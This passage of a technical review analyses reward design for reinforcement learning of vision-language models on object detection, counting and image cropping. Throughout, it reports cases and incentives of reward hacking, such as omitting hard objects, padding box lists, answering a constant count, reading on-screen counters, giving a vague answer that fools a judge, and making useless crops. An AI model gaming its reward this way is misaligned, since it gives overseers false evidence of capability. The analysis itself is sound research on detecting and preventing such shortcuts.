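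The repetition term penalizes recurring sequences of elements within the list of boxes. Adding it lowered recall by 1.1 points and mAP by 0.5, while precision barely changed. The article suggests that the model became too conservative. Another possible cause is that the penalty counts repeated labels, though the article does not specify whether it does. A correct answer for four plastic chairs must contain "plastic chair" four times, so such a penalty would lower the reward for reporting all of them.

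Differences this small may disappear if the experiment is repeated. The table gives one result per reward, and according to the article, separate training runs with the cosine and repetition terms led to different patterns of reasoning. Only the gain from the cosine term is large enough to stand out.

### Why the 2023 run held up

VLM-R1 had no penalty for diverging from the starting model or for predicting boxes for absent objects, but neither omission can fully explain its trouble, because Susano Pinto and colleagues used neither penalty. The explanations below are inferences from the two set-ups, because no experiment isolates the cause.

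The difference most likely comes from confidence scores. The Google detector learned to estimate how good each box was, so it could rank doubtful boxes last, where mAP does not penalize them. VLM-R1 gave every box a confidence of 1, so a false kite in one image could rank ahead of a real kite in another, and surplus boxes could greatly lower the benchmark score.

Later work on models trained without these rewards supports the importance of ranking. *DetPO* (2026), a method for improving detection prompts, added confidences to the boxes of a vision-language model. Scores based on the model's own output probabilities raised mAP from 19.4 to 21.6, while similarity scores from a separate image-text model lowered it to 16.4. Bekhouche and colleagues consider mAP undefined without confidences, so they report precision, recall and F1 for vision-language models instead.

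If this explanation is right, the Google result is less reassuring. Reward and mAP may have risen together because surplus boxes do little to lower either one. The detector could have reported many absent objects with low confidence without a visible effect on either curve. The paper does not give the precision of the full list.

A second experiment in the same paper is better evidence that a per-image reward can substitute for a dataset metric. The task was panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or a background region. The reward summed the IoU of matched regions and subtracted 0.3 for each unmatched one. The dataset metric, panoptic quality, which also penalizes unmatched regions, rose from 43.1 to 46.1.

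Other differences probably helped. After imitation training, the Google detector reported too few objects, so longer lists were initially an improvement. Its output was limited to 600 tokens, or 100 boxes, and COCO's evaluation has the same 100-box limit. VLM-R1's prompts, by contrast, named the absent categories, so a policy could produce the full list by copying the question. GRPO's rescaling may have amplified small differences between such lists, whereas the REINFORCE update used the difference between two rewards without rescaling it.

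Setting all the Google detector's confidences to 1 and recalculating its mAP could separate some of these explanations without further training. If the score fell sharply, the ranking had been limiting the surplus boxes' effect on it. If the score stayed about the same, the penalty for duplicates and the shorter output would explain more of the result.

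## Matching rewards, missing boxes and empty answers

Because text answers usually lack the confidence scores that average precision needs, many developers score the boxes directly. A program pairs predicted boxes with true ones, adds up the IoU of the pairs and divides the total by a box count. Depending on which count the designer chooses, a policy can raise the reward by leaving out objects, by adding boxes, or by either method.

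### Pairing boxes with objects

The simplest rule scores each true box by its IoU with the predicted box that overlaps it most. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) rejects this rule because a model can draw five nearly identical boxes around one element without penalty. One-to-one matching pairs one of the five with the element and leaves the other four unmatched.

The order of pairing matters when objects stand close together. Suppose that two dogs have true boxes of the same height, each 120 pixels wide, and that a policy draws both boxes 40 pixels too far left. If the dogs are 70 pixels apart, the IoU values are:

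| | Left dog | Right dog |
|---|---|---|
| First predicted box | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Second predicted box | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Greedy matching takes the highest value first, which pairs the second box with the wrong dog and leaves 0.04 for the other pair, for a total of 0.64. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total, which is 1.00 here. It makes a table of penalties, with larger penalties for lower overlap, subtracts the smallest penalty from each row and column, and adjusts the table until it can pick one zero in every row and column. It does not have to try every pairing, and five boxes and five objects already have 120 possible pairings.

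The algorithm makes as many box-object pairs as the shorter list allows, even if a box does not touch its object. Unless the reward code removes weak pairs, an object can count as matched when the model has not found it.

### What the total is divided by

The next table applies five denominators to the scene with the cup and the dog. All boxes for real objects are exact, and the three spurious boxes overlap no real object.

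| Answer | Predicted boxes | True boxes | Larger of the two | Average of the two | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Cup, dog and three spurious boxes | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

If the reward is the summed IoU divided by the number of predicted boxes, a policy can score higher by leaving out hard objects. Suppose an image contains a dog and a cup. Boxing only the dog, exactly, earns a reward of 1, and adding a cup box with an IoU of 0.6 lowers it to 0.8. Dividing by the number of true boxes instead encourages extra boxes, because an extra box may match an object and never lowers the reward.

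Dividing by the larger of the predicted and true counts penalizes both missing and extra boxes. *VisionReasoner* (2025) does this with Hungarian matching, and *More with Less* (2026) does it with greedy matching on satellite and aerial images. Some guessing still goes unpenalized, as with the odLength reward of Shen and colleagues. *HOI-R1* (2025), which detects people and the objects they interact with, divides its box term by the true count and its label terms by the larger count, so only the label terms discourage long lists.

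Dividing the total IoU of the matched boxes by the average of the predicted and true box counts gives a soft version of the F1 score. An extra box then raises the expected reward if its expected IoU exceeds half the current score, so at a score of 0.8 it needs an expected IoU above 0.4. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) combines F1 with the quality of the matches.

The F2 score gives missed objects more weight and lowers that break-even point from 0.4 to 0.16. *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* (2026) compared soft F1 and soft F2 in training a model to mark fraudulent passages in short videos, where time segments replace boxes. Mean IoU was 29.8 with soft F1 and 26.5 with soft F2. The F2 version found more of one class of fraud, but its recall for the rarest class fell from 1.00 to 0.46.

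### Averaging over matched pairs

An average over matched pairs ignores both missing and surplus boxes. In *SpatialThinker*, Batra, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained models to list objects and their relations before answering a spatial question. Their box reward averaged a variant of IoU over the matched pairs. The researchers report that the models hacked this reward by producing far too many objects and relations, which raised the chance that some of them would match well.

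They added a count reward, whose part for objects is

max(0, 1 − |predicted objects − true objects| ÷ true objects)

With two true objects, this gives 1 for two boxes, 0.5 for one or three, and 0 for four or more, so forty boxes score no worse than four. The count reward also ignores where the boxes are, so it works only alongside a term that takes location into account.

*Training Qwen3 VL to label bbox* (2026) describes how a developer taught a small model to find windows on building façades. The first runs used the same kind of average, and the model learned poorly. The developer then divided by the larger number and added a little credit for near misses, and the reward rose from 0.2 to about 0.8 in 80 steps. The developer made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much the new denominator contributed.

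*Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses an even laxer reward. It averages only the pairs above an IoU threshold and gives 1 if that average exceeds 0.5. One good box is therefore enough for the full reward, even if the answer misses other objects or includes wrong boxes. The training prompts came from RefCOCO and had one target each, so there were no other objects to miss, but the policy could still have added wrong boxes without penalty.

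### Three published rewards on the same scene

Visual-RFT, by Liu and colleagues, adds together the average IoU, an average confidence reward and a format reward. Both averages divide by the number of predicted boxes. For the confidence reward, a matched box receives its stated confidence c, and an unmatched box receives 1 − c.

*Artemis* multiplies three factors. The first is the mean of GIoU, label agreement and F1. The second is the smaller of the predicted and true counts divided by the larger, and the third is the share of true boxes with a match.

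Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MedMO*, a model for medical images, divide by the number of true boxes. Each pair earns

(5 × (1 − edge error) + 2 × (GIoU + 1) ÷ 2) ÷ 7

where the edge error is the sum of the four coordinate errors divided by twice the image diagonal. The formula has optional penalties for missed and surplus boxes, but both are 0 by default.

The table leaves out format credit and sets all confidences to 1. The values for *Artemis* rest on the assumption that GIoU and label agreement are averages over the matched pairs. The misplaced cup box has the right size and label but lies 100 pixels to the right of the cup's edge.

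| Answer | Liu and colleagues (maximum 2) | *Artemis* (maximum 1) | Deria and colleagues (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and dog | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog only | 2 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Dog and misplaced cup box | 1 | 0.42 or 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Cup, dog and three spurious boxes | 0.80 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0/0 | 0 | 0 |

The best strategy under Visual-RFT's reward is to report only the most certain box, but the training results show no sign that the model adopted it. On eight COCO categories with eight training images each, a 2-billion-parameter model's mAP rose from 19.6 to 47.4, compared with 30.2 after imitation training. A policy that left out most objects would be unlikely to reach that score. However, the runs lasted only 200 steps, and because each prompt named one category, many images probably contained few objects to omit.

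The confidence term has a separate flaw. If a box with stated confidence c matches with probability p, its expected confidence reward is pc + (1 − p)(1 − c), which is highest at c = 1 when p is above one half and at c = 0 when it is below. The policy therefore earns most by stating extreme confidences, so a box with a 60% chance of matching gets the same confidence as one with a 95% chance. The policy can also earn the full confidence reward by drawing a box that is sure to miss and giving it a confidence of 0. If its only box would have an IoU of 0.7 when it matches, a deliberate miss has a higher expected reward unless the real attempt has at least a 59% chance of matching.

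The Artemis reward penalizes a missing object heavily, because the omission lowers F1 and both of the other factors. But a second box restores the count, so adding a misplaced box for the cup roughly doubles the reward compared with boxing only the dog. With the misplaced box, the reward is 0.42 if the code discards pairs without enough overlap and 0.61 if it keeps them. Under the larger-count denominator, the same guess would not have changed the reward.

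*Artemis* also rewards boxes that the model lists while reasoning. This reward adds up weights for the true objects found, with 0.8 for the object in question and 0.2 shared among the others, and has no penalty for extra boxes. *Artemis* reports that the model tended to generate a large number of candidates, as expected from the denominator analysis. In response, *Artemis* set strict thresholds, an IoU of 0.8 and a label similarity of 0.9. These make a random box less likely to be rewarded, but still don't penalize it. COCO mAP was 31.0 with the reasoning reward and 30.7 without it, so the long lists did little visible harm to the final answers.

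Under MedMO's formula, the misplaced cup box scores 0.70 on its own, although it does not touch the cup. Its edge errors are small relative to the image diagonal, so it gets substantial credit for being in the right region. The formula does not penalize surplus boxes, but the full training reward penalizes overlong answers, which may limit the number of boxes.

Deria and colleagues report that the box reward rose from almost 0 to about 0.45 within 100 steps and then levelled off. Over the whole reinforcement learning stage, IoU rose from 8.8 to 13.3 on chest X-rays but only from 38.5 to 38.9 on lesions and from 54.6 to 55.0 on bacteria. Boxes that miss their targets can earn 0.45, so much of the early rise may have come from answers becoming readable.

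### Images without a target

If the prompt asks only for a kite and the image contains none, the correct answer is "None". But with no predicted or true boxes, IoU and F1 become 0/0, so the designer has to choose a value for them.

Deria and colleagues give every answer to an image with no target a reward of 0.5, which they call neutral. Since a reward shared by the whole group cancels out, 0.5 has the same effect as 0 or 1. The policy then learns about boxes only from images with a target, where an empty answer gets 0 and even a poor box gets something. On its own, this reward favours drawing a box on every image, including scans of healthy patients, though the separate reward for correct labels may counteract this.

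A constant reward makes more sense when the annotation is missing but the object may be there. In *SpatialCORE*, Sultan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an automatic detector to produce reference boxes for spatial questions. Of 5,643 training questions about objects that a box could mark, only 4,007 received one. For the rest, the box reward is 0 whatever the model draws, so the model is not penalized for finding an object the detector missed.

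If annotators know that the object is absent, an empty answer should earn more than a box. Let p be the probability that the target is present, r the expected reward for boxing it when it is, and d the extra reward for an empty answer when it is absent. An empty answer earns 0 when the target is present. Drawing a box then pays if

p × r > (1 − p) × d, or p > d ÷ (r + d)

If the policy cannot tell whether an image contains a kite, p is the share of training images that contain one. The table assumes that the policy's box is exact half the time and misses otherwise, so r is 0.5. The last column applies GRPO's rescaling to large groups in which half of the answers are empty.

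| Extra reward for "None" (d) | Boxing pays above this share of images with a kite | The same with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 67% | 63% |

Without rescaling, a designer can tune the incentive through d. With rescaling, any positive d has the same effect, because an image without a kite gets only two kinds of answer, empty answers and boxes, and their advantages are always +1 and −1. The main control is then the share of training images that contain a kite. The break-even share depends on how well the policy locates kites, and would fall from 63% to 50% if every box were exact. If half of the training images contain a kite, a weak policy therefore has an incentive to answer "None" every time, and it then gets no practice at drawing boxes.

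An unbalanced set of images can also hide the problem. If 5 of 100 images contain a kite and a correct "None" earns a reward of 1, a model that always answers "None" gets an average reward of 0.95. In their detection experiments, Liu and colleagues first ask the model whether the category is present and request boxes only if it is.

### Credit for empty or wrong answers

Until every answer is readable, format credit can favour the empty answer, because "None" is easier to write correctly than a list of labelled coordinates. Suppose that an empty answer always parses and an attempt parses with probability a. If format has weight f and perception has weight w, the attempt pays only if its expected perception score, when readable, exceeds

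(f ÷ w) × (1 − a) ÷ a

| Share of attempts that parse | Score needed, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Score needed, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 come from *Training Qwen3 VL to label bbox*, and *Artemis* weights format and answer equally. With equal weights, a policy that breaks the format half the time cannot gain by predicting boxes, even if they are perfect. This may have contributed to the damage from heavy format weights in OPERA.

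Designers can avoid the problem by withholding format credit from empty answers. For prompts about a single object, *Artemis* accepts the format only if the answer contains at least one box. *More with Less* gives no separate format credit. An unreadable answer earns 0, and a readable one earns its box score.

Extra reward for partly correct answers can also outweigh the reward for accurate perception. In one run, *Complementing Text Based Moderation with Multimodal Grounding* added two terms, each with a weight of 0.2, for predicting the right number of segments and for placing their centres close to the true ones. The training reward rose to about 1.0, but the mean IoU was only 2.19, compared with 13.48 for a pure IoU reward, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking. If each extra term is at most 1 before weighting, the two add at most 0.4 to the reward, so either other terms also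 rewarded poor segments or the model did much better on its training videos.

If poor boxes earn too little credit, a model may stop drawing boxes. Sultan and colleagues subtract 0.3 for each surplus box and add 0.05 for attempting a relevant one. When they started reinforcement learning without imitation training, the box reward stayed between −0.125 and +0.003 and ended at 0.000, and the model stopped drawing boxes. Its reasoning and the format of its final answers remained stable.

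The final value of 0.000 is puzzling because the published reward also penalizes an empty answer whenever a reference box exists. The run may have used a version without that penalty. An empty answer would then have earned 0 and poor boxes less than 0, so returning no boxes would have been the best available strategy.

After imitation training on 1,000 examples, the same method kept the box reward between 0.15 and 0.33, and 95% to 100% of the responses contained boxes. Sultan and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned the output format from the examples. The examples may also have made its first boxes accurate enough to earn more reward than leaving boxes out.

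## Counting without looking

A count is a single number, so a policy can get it right without finding any of the objects. If the prompt asks how many dogs are in the scene with the cup and the dog, a policy that answers 1 to every counting question earns the same reward as one that finds the dog in the image.

### The best blind answer

Suppose that five training images contain 2, 2, 3, 5 and 12 objects. A policy that ignores the images has to give the same answer to all of them. The best choice depends on the reward:

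| Constant answer | Exact match | Average absolute error | Average relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 7.2 | 2.88 |

Under exact match, the best single answer for all the images is 2, the most common count. Under absolute error, it is the median, 3, because raising the answer by one reduces the error on every image with a larger count and increases it on all the others. Relative error divides each error by the true count, so being off by one gives an error of 1/2 on an image with two objects but only 1/12 on an image with twelve. The best answer is then a weighted median, in which each image has a weight of 1 ÷ true count. The two images with two objects have 62% of the weight, so the answer is 2.

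If the reward is 1 minus the relative error, a model that always answers 2 gets an average reward of 0.65 on these images. A training curve that levels off at 0.65 is therefore no evidence that the model has learned to count. Any counting reward needs to be compared with a baseline like this one, which a model can reach without looking at the image.

Under GRPO, absolute and relative error produce the same advantages. All answers in a group concern the same image, so dividing their errors by the true count shrinks the differences between them by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the group's standard deviation. A blind policy that sometimes answers 2 and sometimes 3 therefore drifts towards 3, which is closer to the truth on three of the five images. Relative error gives small counts extra weight only in variants such as Dr. GRPO that skip the division by the standard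 deviation.

### A judge that accepts vague answers

In pilot experiments for GLM-4.1V-Thinking and GLM-4.5V, the policy learned a better strategy than always giving the same number. After more than 500 training iterations, it answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the language model judging its answers accepted this. It answered a question about relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". The vague count would be true for four of the five example images, twice the best blind score under exact match.

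A learned judge compares the meaning of two texts. If the reference answer is 7, "a correct number between 0 and 10" does not contradict it, and the word "correct" even implies agreement. An exact parser needs a single number to compare with 7, so this answer gets no reward. A careless parser that takes the last number would read 10, so the answer would still be marked wrong on most images.

The developers now require the model to put its final answer between special markers, and the reward code compares only the marked text with the reference. Numerical answers in mathematics go through a symbolic algebra program. The developers also turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, which lowers the score from random guessing. But for general questions about images, the code tries an exact match first and sends answers that don't match to a learned judge. A vague phrase between the markers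 would still reach that judge, so the protection also depends on how strict the judge is.

### Counting repetitions in video

*Your VLM is not good at counting pushups* (2026), by Li, Chen and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of counting shortcuts. They built PushupBench, a set of 446 exercise clips averaging 37 seconds, and used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to count repetitions. Their training runs produced three shortcuts.

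People often exercise in sets of ten, so 10 is the most common count in both the training data and the benchmark. Some versions of the model answered 10 for 99% of the videos and were exactly right 11% of the time. On the benchmark, answering 10 every time scores 9.9%, while the untrained model scores 8.2%.

Li and colleagues therefore also report R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from always answering the average count. It is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for errors as large as the constant average's, and negative for anything worse. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both score 10.9% on exact match, but only Gemini's answers rise and fall much with the true count. Gemini's R² is 0.49, while GPT-5's is 0.01.

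The researchers calculated what a constant 10 would earn on their first training set of 968 videos, none with fewer than six repetitions:

| Reward | Average for always answering 10 |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.11 |
| 1 minus relative error, at least 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 if exact, 0.5 if off by one, 0.2 if off by two, otherwise −0.3 | 0.02 |

They call the relative-error reward the most vulnerable of the three, yet it led to the highest R² in their comparison, even though the model's answers collapsed towards 10 early in training. GRPO probably explains this. It compares each answer only with other answers to the same video, so a high score for guessing without looking does not by itself push the policy towards guessing. When the true count is 25, the relative-error reward still scores a guess of 20 above a guess of 10, whereas exact match gives both zero.

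The habit also predates the training, since the untrained model's answers already clustered around 10. The team removed every video with exactly ten repetitions to break the habit. At the same time, they dropped a dataset in which many movements were too fast to follow at five frames per second. These two changes left 391 videos.

| Model | Exact match | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.2% | −0.34 |
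| Trained on 968 videos | 5.9% | 0.23 |
| Trained on 391 videos | 14.5% | 0.38 |

After the first run, the model's exact-match score was lower than before training, although its answers followed the videos far better. Exact match alone would therefore have been misleading. The second run improved both scores, but it is unclear how much the absence of ten-repetition videos contributed. Under the relative-error reward, answering 10 still gets a reward of 0.89 when the true count is nine and 0.91 when it is eleven. Even without the 103 ten-repetition videos in the first training set, the reward for always answering 10 would have averaged 0.61.

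**Halving the number of frames.** To capture a repeated movement, a video needs at least two frames per repetition. In early experiments the team sampled exactly that many, so a clip with 12 repetitions reached the model as 24 frames. The training reward rose steadily while the benchmark score stayed flat, because the model had learned to answer with half the number of frames. The team then switched to five frames per second for every video. Longer clips still tend to contain more repetitions, but the model can no longer get the answer by halving the number of frames.

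**Reading the screen.** Many fitness videos display a timer or a repetition counter. The researchers searched 23,040 answers from an early run for phrases such as "counter shows" or "timer starts from":

| True count | Answers that mention on-screen text | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1.3% | 27.6% | 31.1% |
| 6–10 | 2.2% | 33.3% | 9.0% |
| 11–15 | 4.7% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
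| 16–20 | 6.3% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| 21–30 | 5.5% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| 31–50 | 18.0% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| 51 or more | 29.4% | 30.0% | 2.2% |

Overall, the shortcut accounts for less than 5% of the correct answers. But above 15 repetitions, the table implies about 85 correct answers, of which about 75 mention on-screen text. Under an exact-match reward, the policy would have learned little from long sets except to read the screen. The true share could be higher, because a text search misses answers where the model read a counter without mentioning it.

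The team removed 105 of 4,453 training videos because of visible clues and edited the counters out of the benchmark clips. It also excluded videos with fewer than six repetitions, since the model already handled them reasonably well. But this removed the videos on which honest counting succeeded most often.

The final model also improved by 0.5 to 2.75 points on four general video benchmarks. On one of them, its score for counting actions rose by 7.7 points, but its score for counting objects fell by 17.6.

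### When a video model ignores the order of events

Shortcuts like these raise the question of when a model stops using the video, and whether training can reverse this. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) followed this over the course of training, using video question answering rather than counting. The test had 640 five-option questions about the order of events. The model answered each question twice, once with the original video and once with the frames shuffled. If it relied on the order of events, its answer should often change.

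When the model was rewarded only for correct answers and format, shuffling the video left 75% to 78% of its answers unchanged during the first 16 training steps. That share jumped to about 91% between steps 16 and 24, and it did the same in a second run with a different random seed. Xu then subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. With a penalty strength of 1, the share of unchanged answers rose to 89% and then fell to 67%. With a strength of 2, it settled around 48%.

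Xu reads the decline as a return to watching. The paper's averages for unchanged answers, accuracy and the overlap between the two allow a closer look:

| Penalty strength | Correct, unchanged | Correct, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| 1 | 47% | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 38% | 17% | 10% | 35% |

Correct answers that depended on the order of frames rose from 4% to 17%, which supports Xu's reading. But accuracy fell from 82% to 55%, and wrong answers that changed when the frames were shuffled increased even more. The penalty may explain this, because at a strength of 1, a correct answer that shuffling doesn't change earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The policy can therefore increase its reward by giving up correct answers or by answering less consistently, and neither requires using the video.

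The test also measures only whether a model uses the order of the frames, which is narrower than whether it watches the video. Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model can study the frames closely, infer the answer from one of them and still count as using a shortcut.

To test whether timing matters, Xu took versions of the unpenalized model from before, during and after the jump and trained each for another 50 steps at a penalty strength of 1. The share of unchanged answers ended at 60% for the version from before the jump and at roughly 74% to 78% for the one from during it. For the version from after the jump, it stayed between 78% and 88%. Xu concludes that early intervention prevents the shortcut and that late intervention does not easily undo it. However, the first claim is hard to reconcile with the run that had the same penalty from its first step, which still developed the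 shortcut before partly reversing it. As for the second, 50 steps may be too few for a reversal. All these runs used one model, and only the unpenalized run had a second seed.

### Partial credit for close counts

Exact-match rewards are common where counts are small. *Reason-RFT* (2025) uses one for questions about how many blocks remain after someone adds or removes a few. A model counting a crowd of 500 people would almost never get the exact number, so rewards for large counts usually allow some error. *Youtu-VL* uses exact match only for small counts.

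Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdVLM-R1*, compared two tolerant rewards on images of sheep, video game characters, pedestrians, wheat heads and cars. The flat version gives 1 for any answer within 50% of the true count. Under that rule, an answer of 30 earns full reward for every image with 21 to 59 objects. The graded version gives 1.5 minus the relative error within the same limit and 0 outside it. These are the average errors on 600 test images, which also include manatees:

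| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 96.8 |
| Imitation | 29.9 | 27.5 |
| Flat reward | 32.4 | 38.8 |
| Graded reward | 25.2 | 24.1 |

The flat reward did worse than imitation at both sizes, as we would expect if it stops distinguishing answers once they are roughly right. The graded reward did best, but Wang and colleagues note that the model's answers vary less than the true counts and cluster on certain values. The model's R² of 0.88 shows that it was not giving one constant answer. But the test images of video game characters contain 365 objects on average and those of cars only 42, so a model can get part of that R² by recognizing the type of scene. A fairer baseline would use the best constant for each category.

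In *REC-RL*, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2026) replaced the straight line with a bell curve, e^(−20 × relative error²), which falls off faster. They also asked the model to state a range before its answer and rewarded ranges that contained the true count and had both ends close to it. The average error on the test set was 5.86 with the graded reward of Wang and colleagues, 5.62 with the bell curve and 5.48 with a range term at a weight of 0.2.

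Raising the weight of the range term to 1 gave an average error of 5.68, but the root mean squared error, which emphasizes large mistakes, jumped from 16.5 to 24.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy prioritized fitting the range over the final count. The evidence for that is thin, because a single answer off by about 1,000 among the 3,231 test questions would be enough to cause the jump, and the same measure hardly moved on the validation set.

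On the five example images, the best blind answer under each of these rewards is again 2:

| Reward for the final count | Blind score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 40% |
| Bell curve | 42% |
| Graded within 50% | 56% |
| Flat within 50% | 60% |
| 1 minus relative error | 65% |

Partial credit for near misses provides a training signal on images where none of the model's answers is exactly right, but it also raises the reward for guessing without looking. The bell curve keeps that reward almost as low as exact match does, but on small counts it provides little more signal than exact match. If the true count is 3, an answer of 2 earns only 0.11.

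### One mark per object

A reward can also require the model to mark each counted object with a point or box. *Getting to the Point* (2026) found that training a model by imitation to give points before the count improved accuracy by up to 11.9% over training on the count alone. In reinforcement learning, the effect of requiring marks on shortcuts depends on whether the reward checks where the marks are.

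*GRIT* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 0.5 if the number of boxes in the model's reasoning equals the true count, but it does not check what the boxes contain. For the question about dogs, a single box around the cup would earn the full 0.5. A blind policy can therefore earn the reward by guessing the count and writing that many boxes.

The trained models did not obviously exploit this. When Fan and colleagues removed the count reward and the counting questions, the overlap between the model's boxes and the correct regions fell from 0.39 to 0.35 on familiar datasets and from 0.44 to 0.38 on others. This is weak evidence about the reward itself, because they removed both at once and the runs used only 20 training questions.

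Marks can look like careful counting even when many are wrong. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) let nine models place numbered tags on images without extra training. Qwen3-VL-8B gave a total that matched its number of tags 95% of the time. But for every 100 objects, it missed 47, tagged 11 twice and placed 45 tags where there was no object. These errors nearly cancel, leaving 109 tags for 100 objects. Some of the stray tags may be on real objects, because the photographs are labelled only with approximate object centres.

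The models that point precisely used the tags. When the researchers secretly deleted a correct tag, Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced it 84% of the time, and its final answer matched the number of tags on the image just as often. GPT-5 mini, which points much less accurately, replaced the tag only 33% of the time.

Checking the location makes blind guessing much harder. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) counts a point only if it lies inside an object's mask, credits each object only once, and penalizes both missed objects and stray points through an F1 score. *Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) pairs predicted points with true ones and scores the distances between them. Its published formula divides by the number of predictions, which brings back the incentive to leave out difficult objects. Even so, accuracy on a counting benchmark with 2 to 10 objects per image rose by 17.9 percentage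 points.

The clearest comparison of these options comes from Li, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings*. The drawings include floor plans, circuits and molecules. Where annotated boxes exist, half of the main reward depends on the count, with partial credit for near misses. The other half is the total IoU of matched boxes divided by the larger of the predicted and true counts. It drops to 0 if the number of boxes differs from the stated count. A further term compares the count for the whole drawing with the sum of the model's counts for its four quarters. These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,574 questions:

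| Training reward | Correct counts |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 49.3% |
| Exact count and format | 45.7% |
| Count with partial credit | 49.1% |
| Count and boxes | 50.3% |
| Count and quarters | 52.4% |
| Count, boxes and quarters | 54.3% |

Rewarding the count alone did not improve counting. Adding boxes to the reward helped by one or two points, which could be chance in single runs, but more of the correct counts came with accurate boxes. Among the 722 questions with annotated boxes, the untrained model counted correctly on 203, and only 49 of those answers had boxes with an average IoU of at least 0.5. After training with the full reward, it counted correctly on 283, and 213 of those answers had such boxes. Part of the improvement in boxes may come from learning the box format, since two other models had an IoU of exactly 0 on every correct count.

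A policy can still earn part of this reward by guessing. For the question about dogs, an answer of 1 with a box around the cup would earn half the main reward, and if every box in a group misses, only the count distinguishes the answers. The comparison with the quarters can also be exploited, because the same policy supplies both numbers. If it answers 1 for each quarter and 4 for the whole drawing, it avoids the penalty for disagreement, whatever the drawing contains.

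## Rewards for crops and first drafts

Before answering, some models zoom into part of the image or draft a box that they then revise. To zoom, a model writes the coordinates of a box, and a program cuts that region out, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation.

In *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), zooming in on the region with the evidence was enough to raise an untrained model's accuracy from 50.6% to 77.2%. In the training images, that region takes up a median of 1.1% of the visual tokens, the pieces into which the model divides an image. In a crop of the region, the share is 68%.

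Many projects reward only the final answer. GRPO reinforces whole responses, so when a model crops empty background and then answers correctly, GRPO reinforces the crop too.

### Crops that make no difference

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked the crops that two zooming models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, made on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs. They asked GPT-4o whether each crop clearly showed any object from the question. Only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's had such a crop.

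Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping*, secretly replaced the crops instead. These are the accuracies of DeepEyes on V\*, with a sharp overview of up to 16,384 visual tokens and a coarse one of up to 1,024:

| Crop that the model receives | Sharp overview | Coarse overview |
|---|---|---|
| The one it asked for | 85.9% | 75.9% |
| Random noise | 85.4% | 74.8% |
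| The correct region | 87.5% | 77.5% |

The model did almost as well with noise as with a real crop. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training, in which the overview and the crop had the same resolution, so the model could usually answer without the crop.

A bonus for zooming doesn't solve this. DeepEyes earned extra reward when it answered correctly and made at least one tool call, whatever the call showed. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the same bonus in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*. The model often answered before using the tool, which they call reward hacking.

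### Why crops grow in one study and shrink in another

Zhao and colleagues wanted to make the crop necessary. For each training image, they lowered the resolution step by step until the model's answer changed, then used that lower-resolution version as the overview while still taking crops from the original. They rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, and added a bonus for using the tool when the answer was correct.

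The model came to depend on its crops. Its V\* accuracy was 11.0 points higher with correct crops than with noise, compared with a gap of 3.2 points for a model trained in the usual way. But Zhao and colleagues report that the crops grew steadily during training, because a larger crop contains more sharp detail and makes it easier to answer correctly.

The paper gives no crop sizes, but its overlap scores partly fit this account. On V\*, the average IoU between crop and evidence was 25.7% for questions about attributes and 21.0% for questions about spatial relations, compared with 39.1% and 30.3% with the usual training. A lower IoU can also come from misplaced crops. On HR-Bench, another high-resolution benchmark, the scores hardly differed.

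Dai and colleagues found the opposite. Their four-billion-parameter model always has access to the full image, from which the crop is taken. It learns to answer by imitating a frozen copy of itself that receives the correct crop, and a separate reward trains the choice of region. They compared answer correctness and IoU as the reward for this choice. The table also includes a model trained without a region reward. All figures come from ZoomBench, a benchmark of fine details.

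| Reward for the region | Median crop, share of image | Mean IoU | Correct answers without a crop on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50% | 0.54 | 22.05% |
| Correct answer | 1.00% | 0.23 | 54.44% |
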